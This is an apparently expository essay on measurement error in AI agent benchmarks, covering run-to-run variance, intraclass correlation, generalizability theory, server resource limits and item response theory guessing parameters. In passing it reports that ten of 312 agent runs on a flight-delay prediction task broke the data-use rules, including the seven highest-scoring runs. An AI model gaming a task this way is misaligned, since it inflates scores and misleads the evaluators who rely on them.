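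Classical test theory predicts that when results are unsteady, a repeat run will on average go worse after a pass and better after a failure, because lucky runs are over-represented among passes and unlucky ones among failures. Sediqin and colleagues found this pattern on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The declines and improvements nearly cancelled out in the average, so a stable total can hide them. A list of tasks that an agent "can do", taken from one run, therefore overstates the agent's ability on those tasks.

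Five runs may not even be enough to determine how many tasks have unstable results. In one round of testing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had unstable results on 25% of 87 tasks. In a second round, which used 50 of the same tasks, it had unstable results on 46%.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) puts a number on how far repeated results agree within groups. Mustahsan and colleagues used it with tasks as the groups:

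ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task)

An ICC of 1 means the agent always passes or always fails any given task, and an ICC of 0 means that knowing the task doesn't help predict the result. Models with web search were run 64 times per question on all three levels of GAIA, a set of questions that call for research and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The last column below, calculated from the variances published for these runs, shows the chance that two runs on the same question have different results.

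| Test | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
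| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

On Level 3, GPT-5's results differed between attempts at the same question about twice as often as GPT-4o's did, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the Level 3 results that GPT-5 is both more accurate and more consistent. GPT-5 had a higher ICC because its success rates varied much more from question to question. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its success rates varied little.

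They also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it. The FRAMES results show why this rule is too strict. GPT-5's ICC was much lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy was 14 points higher, about 20 times the standard error from run-to-run variation after 64 runs per question. GPT-5 was certainly better on those 50 questions. The size of the gain on the other 774 questions in FRAMES is less certain, and more runs on the same 50 would not settle it. GAIA Level 3 has the same limitation. It has only 26 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy is 28% to 60%, even after 64 runs of each question.

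The ICC also depends on the number of runs. For GPT-5 on Level 1, it fell from 0.797 with two runs to 0.774 with 64, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 32 runs, depending on difficulty, for it to stabilize. Most of this drift comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the task averages as the variance between tasks. With few runs, those averages still contain run-to-run noise. Based on the 64-run figures, that noise alone would produce an ICC of about 0.796 with two runs, almost exactly the reported value. Subtracting the noise (the variance between runs of the same task, divided by the number of runs) from the variance of the task averages would remove the bias, though an estimate from two runs would still be imprecise.

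A more basic limit is that this ICC measures how well one agent's results separate the tasks, not how well the benchmark separates the agents. If half the tasks in a benchmark are trivial and half are impossible, every agent has an ICC of 1 and scores 50%. If instead all tasks are equally hard, so that a strong agent passes each with probability 0.8 and a weak agent with probability 0.2, both agents have an ICC of 0, yet a hundred tasks would almost always be enough to tell them apart.

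Real results can resemble the first case. GPT-6 Astra's five runs on OSWorld imply an ICC of about 0.93. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 91.6% on those tasks, the same score as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Repeated runs and the ranking of agents

To find out whether a benchmark separates agents, an evaluator has to group the scores by agent. Bjarnason and colleagues' published means and standard deviations imply a reliability of about 0.99 for a single run across their twelve configurations. Reliability was high despite noisy runs because the mean scores ranged from 16% to 64%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives similarly high estimates, 0.935 to 0.994, for ranking complete agents on existing benchmarks. Its estimates for ranking the models inside those agents are lower, at 0.148 to 0.841, because scaffolds add variance.

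The answer changes when the agents are closely matched and the test is a single task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. Each run allowed 40 experiments. The score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. Three scaffolds and two models were combined into six agents (called "pairings" in the paper), and each had 52 runs under fixed settings.

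The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents that shared a model, using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Scoring error was too small to explain this, at about a twentieth of the variation between runs.

The paper's published figures imply a reliability of roughly 0.085 for one run. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three runs would raise it to 0.22, and reaching 0.8 would take about 43. Six agents are too few to estimate these numbers precisely, but the paper's own power analysis also shows that many runs are needed, with 39 to 113 per agent to confirm the widest gaps between scaffolds on the two GLM models it tested.

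The task could still detect a larger difference. When the same three scaffolds ran GLM-5.3 instead of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, the average score rose by 0.0091, about seven standard errors. But in a comparison of one run of each, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time.

Getting one good program is easier than ranking agents. Choosing the best of three attempts by their scores on a separate set of flights raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the bigger model did. This works only if the team first rejects attempts that break the rules on using data. Ten of the 312 runs broke those rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

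## Which sources does the variation in scores come from?

Repeating a test on the same tasks shows only how much an agent's score varies between runs. The score could also change with different tasks, another scaffold or a server with more memory. Each source of variation needs a different fix, and rerunning the whole test is often the wrong one, so an evaluator needs to know how much each source contributes.

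### Tasks and runs

The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues use splits the variance of an average score, over n tasks with T runs each, into a part due to the choice of tasks and a part due to luck in the runs:

variance of the mean score = B / n + W / (n × T)

B is the variance of success rates between tasks. W is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. For a task with success rate p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derived the formula from the law of total variance by treating the questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen population.

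When tasks are scored pass or fail, B and W always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the agent's average success rate. An agent that averages 50% therefore has a total of 0.25. The table gives the standard error of this agent's score, in percentage points, if B is 0.15 and W is 0.10.

| Design | Runs in total | Error about new tasks | Error about the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
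| 50 tasks, ten runs each | 500 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Running the same 50 tasks ten times as often lowers the error in estimating performance on new tasks only from 7.1 to 5.7 points, and even unlimited runs would leave an error of 5.5 points. Using those extra runs on new tasks instead lowers the error to 2.2 points.

The last column concerns only the benchmark's own tasks, so it leaves out B. *New Report*, a summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the benchmark's fixed list of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that people rarely care about the fixed list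 itself. Exceptions include a driving theory test with published questions, or a famous open problem that someone wants solved.

Miller recommends averaging each task's runs first and then computing the standard error from those averages, because runs of the same task are not independent. For 50 tasks with ten runs each, the standard error is 5.7 points for new tasks and 1.4 for the same tasks. A common mistake is to treat all 500 runs as independent and use the usual formula for a proportion, which gives 2.2 points, too low for new tasks and too high for the same ones.

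Tasks can also come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Coding benchmarks that take many tasks from one software project probably have the same problem.

### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of B cancels out even if the question is about new tasks, because a hard task is usually hard for both. What remains is D, the variance across tasks of the gap between their success rates:

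variance of the difference = D / n + (W₁ + W₂) / (n × T)

If one agent is better by the same margin on every task, D is zero. If two agents have the components above and their success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, D is 0.06. With one run per task on 500 shared tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if each agent has its own set of 500 tasks. Ten runs per task reduce these standard errors to 1.3 and 2.5 points.

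Wang measured these terms for a very large number of model pairs and found that the part due to runs is typically larger than the part due to tasks. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two very similar models trained from the same starting checkpoint, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from runs. For finished models from different sources, tested on a mathematics benchmark called MATH500, the standard error from tasks was typically less than half of that from runs.

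This changes the choice between adding tasks and repeating runs. New tasks are still never worse than the same number of repeats, but a benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and writing a good one takes far more work than rerunning an existing one. With Wang's ratio of one to six, running every task ten times gives a standard error only about 11% larger than running ten times as many tasks once each. An evaluator who wants to know an agent's absolute level at a certain kind of work needs more tasks, but someone comparing two versions of the same agent can get most of the benefit from repeats.

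Leaderboards usually show single scores and no run-level data. Wang offers a rule of thumb for such cases. With one run per task, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is close to m(1 − m) / n on many benchmarks. (The example above gives 0.26 / n, and the rule gives 0.25 / n.) On 500 tasks with scores around 50%, a lead must therefore be at least 4.4 points to be significant for new tasks.

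### Recovering the split from published results

Few papers publish B and W, but a mean and a standard deviation between runs are enough to estimate them. In the SWE-bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The tasks were the same every time, so that standard deviation reflects only W:

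W = 0.015² × 500 ≈ 0.11

The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23. By this estimate, half of the variance in single results comes from differences between runs, and the other half from some tasks being harder than others.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and anything that affects a whole run, such as a slow server, would inflate it. The share of tasks with mixed results in five runs, 37.4% for this agent, provides a check. If v is p(1 − p), the chance of mixed results on a task is 5v(1 − v). Since v is at most 0.25, the share of mixed tasks must be between 3.75 and 5 times W, so W is between 0.075 and 0.10, or 33% to 44% of the total. The two estimates are compatible, given how imprecise a standard deviation from ten runs is, but the true share is probably closer to two-fifths than to a half.

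### More than two sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three co-authors set out in a 1972 book, extends this split to any number of sources. *Reliability in educational measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) treats it as one of three main frameworks for measurement error, alongside classical test theory and item response theory. For example, a pupil's essay mark may depend on the pupil, the topic, the examiner and combinations of these, as when one examiner dislikes one pupil's style. Researchers estimate a variance component for each source and each combination.

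Whether a component of the variation counts as error depends on what the test is for. If the aim is to rank models, the interaction between model and scaffold is error, because a scaffold that lifts some models more than others can change the ranking. A scaffold that lifts every model equally is harmless, since the ranking stays the same. For a company choosing a complete agent, both effects are real differences between the products.

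With the components in hand, researchers can calculate how reliable a different design would be before anyone pays for it. The literature calls this a decision study. For ranking models on one benchmark with n tasks and s scaffolds, the calculation is

reliability = M / (M + MT / n + MS / s + R / (n × s))

M is the variance between models, MT is the variance from interactions between models and tasks, MS is the variance from interactions between models and scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. Adding tasks reduces the error that MT and R contribute to a model's average score, but not the error from MS, which is MS / s for s scaffolds. This limits how much a longer benchmark can improve precision.

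Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks in October 2026. Nine are from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project, and include nearly 30,000 runs by 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) with 13 scaffolds. The high reliabilities for ranking complete agents and the much lower ones for ranking models (0.148 to 0.841) come from these nine. The other 13, from the Harbor Index collection, each have too few tasks for separate estimates. The researchers used them to check the pooled results.

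Even with unlimited tasks of the same kind, the reliability of model rankings would rise by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites and already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

Pooling the nine benchmarks gives one set of variance components for the whole leaderboard. The variances below are calculated from the published standard deviations and are on the log-odds scale, which converts a success rate p to log(p / (1 − p)).

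| Source of differences between models | Variance | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models | 0.61 | Nothing: this is the signal |
| Some models suit some benchmarks | 0.27 | More benchmarks |
| Some models suit some scaffolds | 0.13 | More scaffolds |
| Some models suit a scaffold on one benchmark only | 0.30 | More benchmarks or scaffolds |
| Some models suit some tasks | 0.77 | More tasks |
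| Everything else, including luck | 3.29 | More tasks or scaffolds |

Task difficulty has a variance of 5.8, nearly ten times the variance between models, but it is not in the table because it cancels out when all models face the same tasks.

With these figures, a ranking of models based on 450 tasks from one benchmark, run with one scaffold, has a reliability of 0.46. Spreading the 450 tasks over nine benchmarks raises the reliability to 0.75. (Hardy and colleagues, who carry the uncertainty in each component through the calculation, report 0.44 and 0.75.) Doubling the number of tasks to 900 then raises it only to 0.755, while running the original 450 with a second scaffold as well takes the same number of runs and raises it to 0.84.

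That last forecast is very uncertain, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, typically a general-purpose one and one or two built for that benchmark. The 95% interval for the model–scaffold component runs from almost zero to nearly three times the estimate. Hardy and colleagues also estimated the agreement between two scaffolds on the order of the same models. For Online-Mind2Web it was 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The broad finding that more tasks alone can't fix these leaderboards is more certain than any single number, because the formula puts a ceiling on reliability wherever scaffolds change the order of models. Like any reliability, these figures also depend on which models are compared.

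Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. About 14 tasks from each would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.71, at a cost of $8,144. That figure is the reliability of rankings. Hardy and colleagues found that the scores themselves were substantially less reliable on every benchmark, which matters to anyone who compares a score with a fixed threshold.

### What one run per combination cannot reveal

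The largest entry in the table, 3.29, is π²/3, a constant set by the type of statistical model Hardy and colleagues used rather than an estimate. It covers two sources of variation that their data could not separate.

Suppose a model passes a task with a certain scaffold, although the model usually fails such tasks and the scaffold usually doesn't help. The scaffold's search tool may happen to suit this model on this task, which statisticians call a three-way interaction. The model would then pass on every run. Alternatively, the pass may have been luck, and the next run would fail. Only repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task can distinguish these cases, and those were rare in the leaderboard data.

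An evaluator deciding whether to add tasks or scaffolds doesn't need to separate luck from three-way interactions, since adding either one averages out both. The distinction matters when the evaluator is considering more runs of the same combinations, because repeats average out only the luck. Running even a subset of the combinations several times would give an estimate of the luck alone.

### Small average effects can hide large ones

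A second analysis of this kind covers safety tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models questions from four benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%.

Scaffolds can have a large effect on individual models. The 0.5% effect is only an average, and the models' scores moved in opposite directions. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and merges the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Part of the cause was that the splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the separate calls were answering a different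 kind of question.

The reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell whether such a score is useless or very good. Gringras sensibly concludes that nobody should use it to decide whether to release a model.

### Servers as a hidden condition

An analysis can't estimate a variance component for a source that never varies in the data. If a laboratory runs every test on the same servers with the same memory limits, those limits shift all its scores in the same direction. The standard deviation between runs stays small, and repeating the tests won't reveal the shift, which shows up only when another laboratory gets a different score.

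Anthropic ran into this problem when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Its system stopped any container that exceeded the memory listed for a task, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider allowed short spikes. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits. Scores at the two extremes differed by 6 points, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on leaderboards.

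The number of infrastructure errors alone is a poor guide to how far a score is off. When limits were loosened from strict to three times the listed resources, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the score didn't change significantly because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. When limits were loosened further, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4 points, as methods that need more resources began to work.

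Memory limits can also change how agents rank. On a task about fitting a statistical network, some models begin by installing a full set of data-science packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between models and servers, and it counts as error in a ranking.

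The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and match. It also recommends setting two resource limits for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher amount at which the system stops the container, chosen so that scores at the two limits differ only by noise.

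Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses the method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with generous resources, chose settings that did not affect the scores, and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Timeouts and errors were rarer than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors come from the models, which refuse a task or exceed their output limit.

### A few tasks can supply most of the noise

W is an average over tasks, and some tasks contribute far more to it than others. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times under the same settings. The test had 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and an ill-tempered simulated user, for 32 test points. The agent passed the automatic checks on 15 points every time and failed one every time. The other 16 changed outcome at least once.

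| Passes in five runs | Test points | Share of run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 16 | 0% |
| 1 or 4 | 7 | 34% |
| 2 or 3 | 9 | 66% |

The shares in the last column are estimates from the published counts. Nine points, just over a quarter of the test, account for about two-thirds of the noise.

The overall quality index varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Podivilov and colleagues take this as a sign that their small test is stable. But the index averages six measures, five of which are ratings by a language model. Judging by the counts, the pass rate alone varies by about 6 points between runs. They attribute 60.5% of the variance in the index to the pass/fail checks.

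An evaluator can use this pattern to estimate the average pass rate more precisely with the same number of runs, by running unstable points more often without changing how much each task counts. Five runs of each of the 32 points make 160 runs and give the average pass rate a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. One run of each stable point and nine of each unstable one also make 160 runs, but reduce the standard error to 2.1 percentage points. The real reduction would be smaller, since some points that passed all five runs would occasionally fail in a longer series.

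Such noise is likely on long tasks with many steps. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, found that runs varied most on complex tasks spanning several applications and least on simple tasks within a single application. On one task, the same model scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679, although every run began from the same state. This fits Bjarnason and colleagues' expectation that runs vary more on longer tasks.

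### Hierarchical models

An agent that passes a task in all five runs may still fail it sometimes. A hierarchical model, which describes individual tasks and their group together, gives a more cautious estimate. It moves each task's result towards the group average, and adjusts it more when there are fewer runs. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the GLM-5.1 data, where the average pass rate was 72.5%, a simple version of the method estimates a success rate of about 93% for a task passed in all five runs and about 19% for a task failed in all five.

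Hierarchical models suit agent tests because runs are expensive and data are scarce. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, is designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. It groups runs within tasks, tasks within subject areas, and so on up to the AI model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. The plain average over all questions is 78%, mainly because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two areas' scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

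That is a better answer if the aim is to predict performance in areas like these two. But two areas provide very little information about how much areas vary in general, so the width of the interval depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the assumptions are at least written down, where others can criticize them. They also conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies wholly inside the other's, which is harder to defend. With very few runs, an interval can be so wide that it contains almost any other, so a poor test could make unequal models look the same.

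*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication behind NIST's summary, uses a related method to split variance and estimate the difficulty of each question. It covers 22 language models tested on three question-and-answer benchmarks. According to NIST, the method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, but required more assumptions about the data. It also revealed a difference that average scores hid. The models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, results were fairly consistent for any one question and differed more between questions. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from models changing their answer to the same question.

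A large W can mean that a task is chance-driven or merely noisy, and the usual hierarchical models don't distinguish the two. Hardy and colleagues' model, for example, is a Rasch model, in which tasks differ in difficulty but success rises with ability at the same rate on all of them. A task on which ability makes no difference breaks that assumption. The model can't give that task its own flat slope, so the mismatch ends up in the interactions and the leftover noise.

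## Can a guessing parameter reveal tasks that are passed by chance?

Item response theory gives each task a curve that shows the success rate at every level of ability. The simplest version is the Rasch model, and adding either of two parameters lets it describe a task on which ability makes no difference. Discrimination sets how steeply the curve rises, and the guessing parameter sets the success rate at which it levels off for agents of very low ability. A high guessing parameter may indicate that agents pass a task by chance, but this parameter is the hardest to estimate, and its estimates are least reliable on tasks that nearly every agent passes.

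### From one parameter to three

The Rasch, or one-parameter, model is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the success rate, θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, usually set so that test-takers' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As θ increases, P follows an S-shaped curve that starts near 0% when θ is far below b, reaches 50% when θ equals b, and approaches 100% when θ is far above b. An agent whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty passes 73% of the time.

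The two-parameter model adds the discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 3, the success rate rises from 5% to 95% between one unit below b and one unit above it. With a = 1, it rises from 27% to 73%, and with a = 0.1, only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

The three-parameter model adds the guessing parameter, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The curve now starts at c instead of zero. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.2, an agent that cannot solve the task passes 20% of the time, an agent with ability −2 passes 30%, one with ability 0 passes 60% and one with ability 2 passes 90%. The formula can be read as describing an agent that first tries to solve the task and, if that fails, guesses correctly with probability c.

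The guessing parameter c can fail to flag a task that agents pass by chance. Suppose every agent passes a task half the time. The model can fit that with c = 0.5 and a difficulty far above any tested agent's ability, or with c = 0 and a = 0, which gives a flat line at 50%. Both fit perfectly, but only the first has a high c. The problem is worse for a task that every agent always passes, which could have c = 1 or just a very low difficulty.

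### What guessing costs

A pass on a task with a high floor says less about the agent than a pass on a task with none. Fisher information measures how much one run tells an evaluator about ability. It is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of a single result:

I = (slope of P)² / (P(1 − P))

For the three-parameter model this works out to

I = a² × L(1 − L) × (1 − c)L / P

where L is the two-parameter curve with the same a and b. The last factor is the share of passes that guessing alone would not have produced. Information adds up over tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table uses a = 1 and shows how many similar tasks would bring the standard error down to 0.3.

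| c | Information at θ = b | Tasks needed | Information two units below b | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 45 | 0.105 | 106 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 67 | 0.034 | 328 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 134 | 0.011 | 994 |

A guessing floor of 20% removes a third of the information a task gives about an agent whose ability matches the task's difficulty, and two-thirds of the information about an agent two units weaker. The loss is larger for weak agents because luck accounts for more of their passes. Guessing makes almost no difference for agents whose ability is far above the difficulty.

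### Why the floor is hard to estimate

The guessing parameter, c, is the success rate of an agent with infinitely low ability. No such agent exists, so estimating c requires extrapolating the curve below the ability of the weakest agent tested.

Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, shows that estimates of the guessing parameter can be unstable. Choi used the answers of 1,000 people to five multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test, and fitted the guessing parameters several times with different priors, the starting assumptions that a Bayesian analysis combines with the data. For the first question, an easy one that 92.4% of people got right, the estimate was 0.32 with a prior that favoured values near 0.2, and 0.82 with a prior that treated all values as equally likely. An 82% chance of success is implausible for a person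 who knows nothing and has five options to choose from. For the second question, which 71% got right, the same change of prior moved the estimate only from 0.40 to 0.42.

The guessing floor is harder to estimate for easy questions because the evidence for a low floor comes from weak test-takers failing, and very few of them fail an easy question. In Choi's simulations, where the true floor was 0.2, changing the prior moved the estimated floor by an average of 0.214 for questions that at least 90% of people answered correctly, and by 0.002 for questions that fewer than 60% answered correctly.

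When Choi lengthened the test from four questions to 40, the effect of the prior on the original questions stayed at 0.23. Extra questions help measure each person's ability more precisely, but they provide no information about another question's floor. Increasing the number of people from 1,000 to 64,000 cut the effect from 0.310 to 0.033.

Choi's model is a variant in which ability runs from 0 to 1, so a person's ability could be at the floor. In the ordinary three-parameter model, the floor is infinitely far away. That model was more sensitive to the prior in a matched comparison. According to Choi, the psychometrician Frederic Lord had documented the difficulty by 1980.

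Agent benchmarks have far fewer test-takers than law schools do, often about a dozen. But an evaluator, unlike an exam board, can run a weak agent on the same task a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts, and can recruit more weak agents, since small old models cost little to run. Both methods supply the missing failures near the bottom of the scale. However, a hundred runs of one weak model measure only that model, and its quirks may not be typical of low ability.

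### When no amount of data is enough

In some versions of the model, different guessing parameters predict exactly the same results. Take the case where every task has a = 1, and write T for exp(θ) and B for exp(b). The three-parameter formula becomes

P = (T + cB) / (T + B)

If we add r to every agent's T, subtract r from every task's B, and adjust c so that cB also falls by r, the changes cancel in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Every success rate therefore stays the same.

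For a task with b = 0 and c = 0.2, setting r = 0.2 reduces the guessing parameter to zero. An agent with no ability that passed 20% of the time by guessing is now described as having an ability of −1.6 and passing 20% of the time through skill. Stronger agents' abilities also rise slightly, and every agent's success rate stays the same. No number of runs could distinguish the two descriptions, so statisticians say that c is not identified.

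Ernesto San Martín and two co-authors proved in 2015 that the problem extends to the full three-parameter model when each test-taker's ability is a free unknown. Matthias von Davier had already asked whether the model is needed in a 2009 commentary, *Is There Need for the 3PL Model? Guess What?* Defenders of the model usually reply that analysts assume a shape for the distribution of abilities, such as a bell curve, which helps them choose between the descriptions. That assumption is easier to accept for thousands of students than for a dozen agents from four companies, and it partly determines the value of c.

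The ambiguity has a more useful solution in the equal-slope case. Because the same r applies to every task, knowing the true floor of just one task fixes r and removes the ambiguity for all the others.

### Better guesses and careless failures

A model with a constant c also treats strong and weak agents as equally good at guessing. But a student who can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing right, compared with 25% for one who can rule out none. In 2006, San Martín and colleagues proposed a model in which the chance of a lucky guess rises with ability. This seems a better description of agents that explore. In the switch-setting puzzle from JafariRaviz and colleagues, an agent that has worked out which switches matter still has to try combinations, but far fewer. However, the model adds another parameter to estimate from the same scarce data, and it makes the line between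 guessing and solving a matter of definition.

At the other end of the curve, strong agents sometimes fail easy tasks. The four-parameter model lowers the ceiling from 1 to a value d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Without d, one careless failure can count heavily against a strong agent. If a = 2 and the agent is four units above the task's difficulty, the model predicts about one failure in 3,000 runs. If the container crashes in 3% of runs, the agent fails about 90 times as often as predicted, and the fit has to lower the agent's estimated ability or distort the task's curve to account for these failures.

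For agents, the ceiling d depends partly on which model is being tested. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models edit games in Roblox Studio, a game editor, and gave each model 16 attempts at each of 84 main tasks. Claude Fable 5 ran out of time on 2.3% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro on none. Safety filters have a similar effect in security tests, where one company's model may refuse a request that another's accepts. A single d per task can't represent either difference.

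### What a floor means for an agent

For a multiple-choice question, a natural first estimate of c is 1 divided by the number of options. Interactive tasks have no equivalent number, and the chance of passing them by random play rises with the step limit. For random play on the opening level of the ARC-AGI-3 game ls20, c would be 0.014 if the limit allowed five plays and 0.5 if it allowed 246. An estimate of c therefore applies only to the step limit the evaluator used when collecting the data.

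A weak agent can also pass a task it couldn't otherwise solve because the answer leaked into its training data. The curve then levels off at a high value for reasons unrelated to luck. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that for language models the lower asymptote may reflect memorisation, habits in choosing answers or the way a prompt is written, rather than random guessing. Leaks also don't reach all models equally, so if two weak models have memorised a task and three have not, no single floor describes all five.

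Li and colleagues also checked whether adding a guessing parameter improves measurement. Their system estimates a model's ability with a short test, choosing each next question from the most informative ones and stopping when the standard error is small enough. They ran it with and without the guessing parameter on five question-and-answer benchmarks, using results from more than 3,000 language models. The table shows the results for their strictest stopping rule. The ability error is the average distance between the short test's estimate of ability and the estimate based on the full set of questions. The accuracy error is the average distance, in percentage points, between the predicted and the real score.

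| Benchmark | Questions used (with c / without) | Ability error (with c / without) | Accuracy error (with c / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 / 61 | 0.064 / 0.078 | 2.3 / 4.9 |
| ARC (science questions) | 89 / 135 | 0.084 / 0.076 | 3.2 / 6.8 |
| HellaSwag | 41 / 81 | 0.157 / 0.141 | 2.0 / 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 70 / 100 | 0.150 / 0.132 | 3.9 / 3.6 |
| WinoGrande | 70 / 198 | 0.155 / 0.121 | 4.8 / 2.5 |

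TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which the model with a guessing parameter did better on every measure. On the others, the model without one often estimated ability with less error, but it also used more questions, so the errors are not quite comparable.

The pattern only partly fits the idea that c measures guessing. The parameter brought little benefit on GSM8K, which consists of maths problems with free-form answers, where blind guessing almost never works. A guessing parameter should help most on a test like WinoGrande, which offers just two options per question, but the accuracy error there was nearly twice as large with it. The experiment tests how well a short test reproduces a long one, not whether each c equals the rate of lucky passes, and it covers questions rather than interactive tasks.

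### Agent studies without a guessing parameter

Recent studies of coding agents mostly leave out the guessing parameter, c. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applied the one-parameter model to four coding benchmarks and treated an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and one for the scaffold. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same model to results from eleven agents that each made four attempts at 250 security tasks. Each task requires the agent to find and repair vulnerabilities that the designers planted in a real code repository, without knowing what or where they are.

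For tasks like these, the omission is probably harmless. A CWE-bench repair passes only if it blocks the designers' attacks and leaves the software working. The designers confirmed that the untouched repository fails every task, so an agent that does nothing scores zero. Random edits would score hardly any higher.

The same model can be badly wrong on a task with a high floor. Suppose a task is hard, with b = 2 and a = 1, but any agent has a 50% chance of passing by luck. Five agents with known abilities attempt it many times. The table shows their true success rates and the simpler models' best fits.

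| Agent's ability | True success rate | One-parameter fit | Two-parameter fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 51% | 19% | 47% |
| −1 | 52% | 39% | 54% |
| 0 | 56% | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| 2 | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The one-parameter model estimates the difficulty at −0.56, which makes the task look easier than average, even though only the strongest agent can solve it even half the time without luck. The two-parameter model estimates a discrimination of 0.25, which is a useful warning that something is odd, but it puts the difficulty at −1.6, even further from the true value.

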